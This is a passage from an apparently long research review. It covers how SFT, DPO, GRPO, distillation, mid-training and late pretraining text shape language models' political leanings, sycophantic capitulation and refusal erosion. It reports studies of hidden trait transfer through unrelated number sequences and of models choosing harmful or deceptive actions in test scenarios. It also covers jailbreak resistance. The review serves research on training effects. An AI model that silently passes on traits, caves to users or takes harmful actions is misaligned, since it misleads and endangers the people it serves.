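where $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO ties the model to its starting point. The researchers used 0.1. For a 60:40 majority, $\log(p/(1-p))$ is 0.405, and dividing by 0.1 gives 4.05. A model that began undecided would end up giving the majority's answer a probability of 98%. Dierking and colleagues describe the same effect for methods of this family, which can turn a slight majority in preference data into a strong preference.

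The researchers suggest that sequences ending in GRPO amplify less because their training signal fades. GRPO learns little when all eight of its sampled answers choose the same option, and a model that gives one option a probability of 99% will do this 92% of the time. DPO had already made the models confident even on balanced data, which would leave a later GRPO stage little to learn from. DPO doesn't depend on sampled answers, so it could still amplify strongly after GRPO. If this account is right, SFT followed by DPO and GRPO scored low because training moved the models only part of the way towards the majority, not because the method reproduces the mixture faithfully.

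Reasoning before answering also reduced amplification. For this version, GPT-5.4 wrote short chains of reasoning supporting the assigned answers, and the models learned to write such chains themselves. Their agreement then rose roughly in line with the mixture. This may be because choosing the most likely word at each step of an argument is different from choosing its most likely conclusion, so a model with a 60% leaning need not reach the same verdict every time.

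Bhatia and colleagues also found that different methods can produce different values from the same data. They scored free-form answers, so option numbers can't explain their result. Besides PPO and DPO, they tried SimPO on their artificial preference pairs. SimPO is similar to DPO, but it doesn't compare the model with its starting version, and it aims to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin. The table shows how much the small Llama model's probability of the preferred stance changed.

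| Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Opposes immigration | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Supports abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Opposes abortion | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

The researchers conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards others. The abortion results don't fit this well, since DPO raised opposition as much as support. DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so larger training steps may partly explain its stronger effect. PPO's weak effect also depends on its settings, since PPO changed the model's stances more when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was smaller.

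### What further training can undo

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training can remove a learned preference. They first used SFT to make 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then varied the mixture of opinions in the last stage of each training sequence, using a second round of SFT in place of SFT alone.

A second round of SFT largely reset the preference. Whatever their starting point, the models agreed equally with both parties when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO kept much more of the old preference, and balanced data left the models close to where they had started. The formula above predicts this, because $\log(p/(1-p))$ is zero when $p$ is 0.5. If a model gives the Republican answer a probability of 99%, that answer has log-odds of 4.6, so DPO would need about 61% Democratic answers in the data to make both answers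 equally likely.

In some sequences with GRPO, no mixture could restore balance. When GRPO came last, after SFT and DPO, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen3 models and 8 of the 11 OLMo-2 models. When DPO came last, it happened to 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen3 models and no OLMo-2 models. The sequence that amplified least was also one of the hardest to correct. However, the three-stage sequences trained the models on the original mixture twice before the attempt to undo its effect, and this extra training may partly explain why the imbalance persisted.

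Two models with the same political leaning can also differ in how easily their answers change. The researchers told models to ignore the question and output the number of the other party's answer. Among two-stage models that ended up leaning Democratic, this changed 39% of the Democratic answers if the first stage had been neutral and 14% if it had already been Democratic. Halving the last stage's changes to the weights flipped 59% of the answers in models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, but only 1% in those that had been Democratic throughout. Similarly, the smaller R1 1776's censorship returned when its weights were stored less precisely.

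One-sided training can also make a model less able to argue the other side on request. As Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one value, the models increasingly failed to follow instructions to answer from the opposite one. Most of these failures came on questions where the models also couldn't tell which answer expressed which side, though the study doesn't establish that one problem caused the other. After a small amount of training on telling the answers apart, Llama's scores for both recognising the two sides and answering from either when asked rose from near zero to over 90%. Its default answers mostly stayed on the trained side, so restoring this ability didn't require removing the preference.

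### Passing a preference to another model

A preference can also spread through distillation on unrelated tasks. Liu and colleagues took pairs of their Llama models that favoured opposite groups and had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller student models on these answers and compared the students of the two models in each pair.

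| Difference in agreement (points) | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The students differed in the same direction as their teachers, but on covered questions their differences were only 2% to 9% as large. Part of this effect may again come from a habit of choosing certain numbers. On the common-sense test, which uses numbered options, opposed teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose "1". But preferences also passed to students through the knowledge test, which uses letters, and through written solutions to the mathematics problems. The repeat runs with new seeds didn't include distillation, so it's unclear how much gaps this small vary by chance.

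Traits can pass much more strongly when teacher and student start from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small teacher models to favour an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained student models on those sequences. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than every control model did, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 points among those students. When one came from the Pythia family and the other from the OLMo family, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

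Other tests of transfer through numbers also found much weaker transfer, or none, between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that favored cats wrote the numbers. After training on them, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

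None of the students in the opinion experiment shared a base with its teacher. The gaps there were small, but they may be larger when student and teacher share a base. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 do share one, and V3 wrote some of R1's training text, so it could have passed on habits that people filtering the text would not have noticed.

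## When the "same base" is not the same

V3 and R1 very probably share a base, but for many other models there is little evidence beyond the name. Two assistants whose bases have the same name can start from different weights, and even when the weights are identical, the base can already have habits that people usually attribute to post-training.

### How a base can differ from its name

One pretraining run produces many checkpoints, and two teams may start from different ones. If one checkpoint was saved before mid-training and the other after it, they can behave very differently, as Olmo 3's checkpoints do (described below).

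A developer can also add more pretraining before fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* took a base that had finished its 550 billion tokens and trained it on one billion more. Half of the extra text was synthetic documents about AI systems, and the rest repeated mid-training data. The original base chose a harmful action over an acceptable one in 45% of test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut this to 1%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 74%. After identical SFT and DPO, the rates were 35% for the original, 15% with the good examples and 46% with the bad ones. The added text was about 0.2% of the total, and a developer who named just the original base would omit the cause of these differences.

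Some models are trained from a finished assistant instead of a base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, but trained R1-Distill-Llama-70B from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. You can't tell this from the names, which follow the same pattern. A trait that the 70B model shares with Meta's assistant may have been there before DeepSeek's training. The smaller R1 1776 is built on that 70B model, so it has been post-trained by Meta, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

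A base may also have been trained on a lot of text written by assistants. *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3-Base's training data was only plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that the base may have learned from those models indirectly. It says it did not deliberately include such answers in the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, but doesn't estimate their share of the data. So although R1-Zero had no SFT, it could have picked up some of ChatGPT's manner before its RL began. Comparing a base like this with its assistant would understate the effect of training on assistant-style text, because the base has already had some of that training.

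### Olmo 3's mid-training jump

Huang and Cai found that, on the moral accounts, Olmo 3 7B's capitulation to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the training data began to include instructions. Deference rose over the same interval, and capitulation to bare challenges followed about 2,000 steps later. Assistants made from the checkpoints before and after this jump would both be "built on Olmo 3 7B", but would start with very different habits.

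Part of the jump came from the model changing its answer less often when nobody pressed it. Before mid-training, its flip rate after a neutral remark was 0.46, so capitulation could not have exceeded 0.54 unless that rate fell. Deference doesn't depend on the neutral remark, so its rise shows that the user's opinion also gained influence. But when the prompt contained no earlier verdict, the model followed the user's opinion about as much as before. So mid-training may mainly have changed how the model behaves after it has given an answer.

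Instruction text in pretraining doesn't always have this effect. Apertus v1 8B, an open Swiss model, also had instruction-style sources in its pretraining data, yet its capitulation was only 0.10 in the finished base and rose to 0.27 with SFT. K2-Horizon 3.7B, another open model, already capitulated at the first checkpoint Huang and Cai measured and showed no sustained trend over 53 checkpoints. Huang and Cai did not retrain Olmo 3 without the instruction data, so the main evidence that this data caused the jump is the timing, and other parts of the training mix changed at the same point.

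Checkpoints close together in pretraining can also yield on different questions. Across the pretraining of the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, using one checkpoint's item map to predict the next checkpoint's map typically removed only 1% to 13% of the remaining error. This probably matters little for finished assistants, because post-training replaces most of the map.

### The final-window experiment

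Two bases can behave alike, even after the same SFT, and still respond differently to later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small Allen Institute model, that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, adding about 1% to its earlier training. Two of the sources were ordinary web text, filtered differently. The others were mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI systems should behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

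All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs aimed at general helpfulness. After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. Their scores for instruction following and general ability were also within about a point of each other.

Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as the drop in the refusal rate during the training that follows SFT. If $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, then

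$$\text{erosion} = R_{\text{after SFT}} - R_{\text{after further training}}$$

Erosion measures how much refusal a model lost, separately from how much it started with. The table shows the average over three seeds on three public sets of harmful requests. The researchers removed any requests that also appeared in the sources of the safety text.

| Refusal lost during DPO (points) | Web-text copy | Safety-text copy | Difference |
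|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web-text copy therefore ended at 57.3% and the safety-text copy at 64.2%. Their post-training was identical, but someone who knew only that both came from OLMo-2-1B would have looked there for the cause of the difference.

The 8.2 points are an interaction between base and recipe, not just a product of the percentage scale, because the log-odds of refusal fell by about 1.8 in the web-text copy and 1.4 in the safety-text copy. But XSTest accounts for about two thirds of the total, so the size of the effect depends a lot on which requests a tester uses.

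Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained one of ten phrases such as "I cannot". The average difference over five sets of requests was 9.3 points by this method and nearly the same, 8.2 points, with a trained classifier.

The three seeds cover SFT, DPO and the evaluation, but not the extra pretraining. Each copy had only one extra pretraining run, of 500 million tokens, so a chance effect at that stage would carry over into all three repeats. A new safety-text copy, trained on the 219 million tokens of safety text once instead of about 2.3 times, showed most of the same protection, which makes a chance effect less likely.

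### Which text protected refusal, and when

Mathematical pages and the second kind of web text gave no protection. The writing about how AI should behave had almost no effect on average, although it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did. So the protection doesn't seem to come simply from exposure to refusals.

The protection from synthetic educational text is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues call it partial because it was strong on XSTest but weak on AdvBench. Yet after DPO, the copy trained on this text had an overall refusal rate that was not significantly different from the safety-text copy's ($p = 0.59$). A language model wrote the educational text, and the safety text contained many draft replies by assistants, so familiarity with assistant-like writing might explain some of the protection, though the experiment didn't test this.

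To test whether the order mattered, the researchers trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets, refusal fell during DPO by 20.9 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the copy trained on it first. A list of the training text alone would not distinguish these two copies.

The effect also appeared with RL. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Both learned about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 in the safety-text copy. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Neither task's reward concerned harmful requests, so RL on checkable problems can weaken a behavior it doesn't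 target, by an amount that depends on the text the base was last trained on.

The researchers repeated the DPO comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, after about 50 billion tokens of pretraining. This pair was less well matched after SFT, with refusal rates of 84.3% for the web-text version and 79.6% for the safety-text version. The web-text version's rate then fell by 25.3 points and the safety-text version's by 10.5, so the safety-text version again started lower and ended higher.

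### How large the last window has to be

The protection weakens when the window is a smaller share of the model's training. In the first three rows below, the window stays the same size, but the model has already been trained on more text.

| Tokens read before the window | Window (tokens) | Share | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 |
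| 4 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | 0.5 |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | Clear |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | Almost none |

(The first figure is 9.1 instead of 8.2 because this comparison includes the overlapping requests.) The 3.0 points at 504 billion tokens could be chance, since the standard deviation across the three seeds was 4.5. At 4 trillion tokens, both copies refused nearly everything on AdvBench even after DPO, which left little room for a difference on that test.

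Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, so a hidden window of 500 million would probably not affect them much. Mid-training is far larger. Olmo 3's was about 1.7% of the text the model had already been trained on, a larger share than any in this experiment. Nobody has shown that the effect depends only on the share and not also on model size, so extending it to Olmo 3 is a guess. But a difference in mid-training is too large to dismiss.

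The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests that sound risky, and a classifier of harmful content showed at most a weak difference between that copy's answers and the web-text copy's. So it had kept a broad habit of refusing rather than better judgement about what to refuse. It scored 0.9 points lower on average on four tests of general ability.

Lu and colleagues looked for effects on other parts of character and found none that were stable. To test sycophancy, they asked questions about philosophy, politics and language research, and scored agreement with the user in three ways: from answer probabilities in plain text, from answer probabilities in the chat format, and from answers the model wrote. The ranking of the copies changed with the scoring method. On questions about persona and values, the differences between copies had no consistent direction. They conclude that the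 last window affected how easily refusal wears away, not the model's values in general. Both tests were exploratory and used 1-billion-parameter models, so it remains unknown whether larger models would show an effect.

### Pretraining on text about AI personas

Two other studies changed pretraining text with the explicit aim of shaping the later assistant, and post-training had nearly opposite effects on the results.

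*Alignment Pretraining* included questions on the Big Five, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Before post-training, base models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but their Big Five scores hardly changed. SFT and DPO then removed most of this effect. Psychopathy scores still looked higher in some models, but the researchers call that result inconclusive.

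By contrast, the effect on harmful choices survived the same post-training, even on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the assistant without added documents chose the harmful action on 31% of these questions, compared with 7% for the one with good examples throughout pretraining. The questions came from writing about AI safety, so their subject was close to that of the documents. Anyone relying on a personality test alone would have concluded that post-training had nearly erased the difference between the bases.

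The assistants also behaved differently depending on when the researchers added the bad examples. They chose the harmful action 45% and 46% of the time when the examples were added only in mid-training or afterwards, and 27% of the time when the examples appeared throughout pretraining. But the model with the lowest rate was also trained on about eleven times as much of this text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

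In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to put a complete assistant persona into the base. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and autonomy. Another model then added a short first-person reflection to about 10% of the pretraining documents, applying the constitution to each document's content. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with and without these reflections, and gave them all the same SFT. In one test, the models had to choose which of four actions fit the constitution. The other measured how often they chose a risky action, such as deception, in moral dilemmas.

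| | Without reflections | With reflections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the constitution, base (%) | 49.3 | 52.1 | 2.8 |
| Followed the constitution, after SFT (%) | 55.2 | 66.7 | 11.5 |
| Fewer risky choices, base (points) | | | 2.8 |
| Fewer risky choices, after SFT (points) | | | 18.2 |

Before SFT, the difference between the two bases in following the constitution could easily have been chance ($p = 0.23$). Someone who tested them then would probably have called them equivalent and attributed the later gap to SFT, although both received the same SFT.

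The prompts also changed between the two measurements. Minder and colleagues gave the base models plain text, but gave the assistants a chat format that included the marker used to introduce each reflection in pretraining. The plain-text test may have failed to bring out a persona that was already there. But the marker is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the advantage after SFT remained when the researchers replaced the chat format with plain labels.

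A better explanation is that the SFT answers expressed the same persona as the reflections, a link Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they used ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the extra benefit on the moral dilemmas disappeared. They also tested removing every SFT example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model pretrained on reflections still cited those articles about 21% as often as it did after full SFT, while the ordinary model never did, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

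This may also explain why the two studies differ. *Alignment Pretraining* used general post-training data with no special connection to its added documents, while Minder and colleagues designed theirs to match. A post-training recipe can therefore reveal or hide a difference between bases, so a comparison that uses only one recipe won't show which differences exist.

Minder and colleagues also found that the order of training affected values and refusal differently. Models trained on the reflections only in mid-training made about as many risky choices as the ordinary model, but they resisted jailbreaks at least as well as models trained on reflections from the start. The jailbreak result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that refusal depends on what a model was trained on last. As in *Alignment Pretraining*, each result comes from a single pretraining run.

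### What outsiders can check

The model card, the description that accompanies a download, is the first place to check which base a model started from. DeepSeek's card names the different starting models of its 8B and 70B distilled versions. The Allen Institute labels its intermediate checkpoints with the training stage and step, so another researcher can start from exactly the same one. A paper's wording is less reliable than its download links. Fraser and colleagues, for example, called two base models instruction-tuned.

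If the weights are public, anyone can measure how far apart two models with the same architecture are. Treat all of a model's weights as one long list $\theta$, and let the bars stand for the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squares. The relative distance is

$$d(A, B) = \frac{\lVert \theta_A - \theta_B \rVert}{\lVert \theta_B \rVert}$$

Two unrelated lists of the same length are nearly at right angles, so the distance between them is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4. Lu and colleagues measured a relative change of about 0.0017 per layer during DPO. A model and its close descendant are therefore easy to distinguish from two models pretrained separately.

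The distance between two models' weights can also help identify which model a third was trained from. Suppose a developer trains an assistant from a base, moving the weights by 0.003, and someone else trains a third model from that assistant, moving them by another 0.004 (invented figures). If the two changes are roughly at right angles, the third model is 0.004 from the assistant and about $\sqrt{0.003^2 + 0.004^2}$, or 0.005, from the base. Its shorter distance to the assistant suggests that it started there. This works only if the weights of both the trained model and its starting point are public, which rules out the experimental Maverick.

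However, the distance a model's weights move is a poor guide to its character. In the one seed for which Lu and colleagues report this distance, DPO moved the weights of the web-text and safety-text copies equally far, to within a tenth of a percent, yet the copies lost different amounts of refusal.

If both bases are public, giving them the same post-training and comparing the results is a more informative test. Lu and colleagues saw a difference between their copies only after SFT, so the test should probably continue past that stage. Release dates can also rule out some influences, as when DeepSeek repeated its R1-Zero method on a Qwen model released before o1.

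Only the developer can say what data a model was trained on in its last stage of pretraining, in what order, and how much of it was generated by other models. Outsiders might find traces of model-generated text in a base's output, but they can't recover the amounts or the order from the weights. They also can't check DeepSeek's account of V3-Base's data. Lu and colleagues ask developers to report the data a model was last trained on alongside its test scores. Researchers can look this up for Olmo 3, but for most of the other bases discussed here they have to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose.
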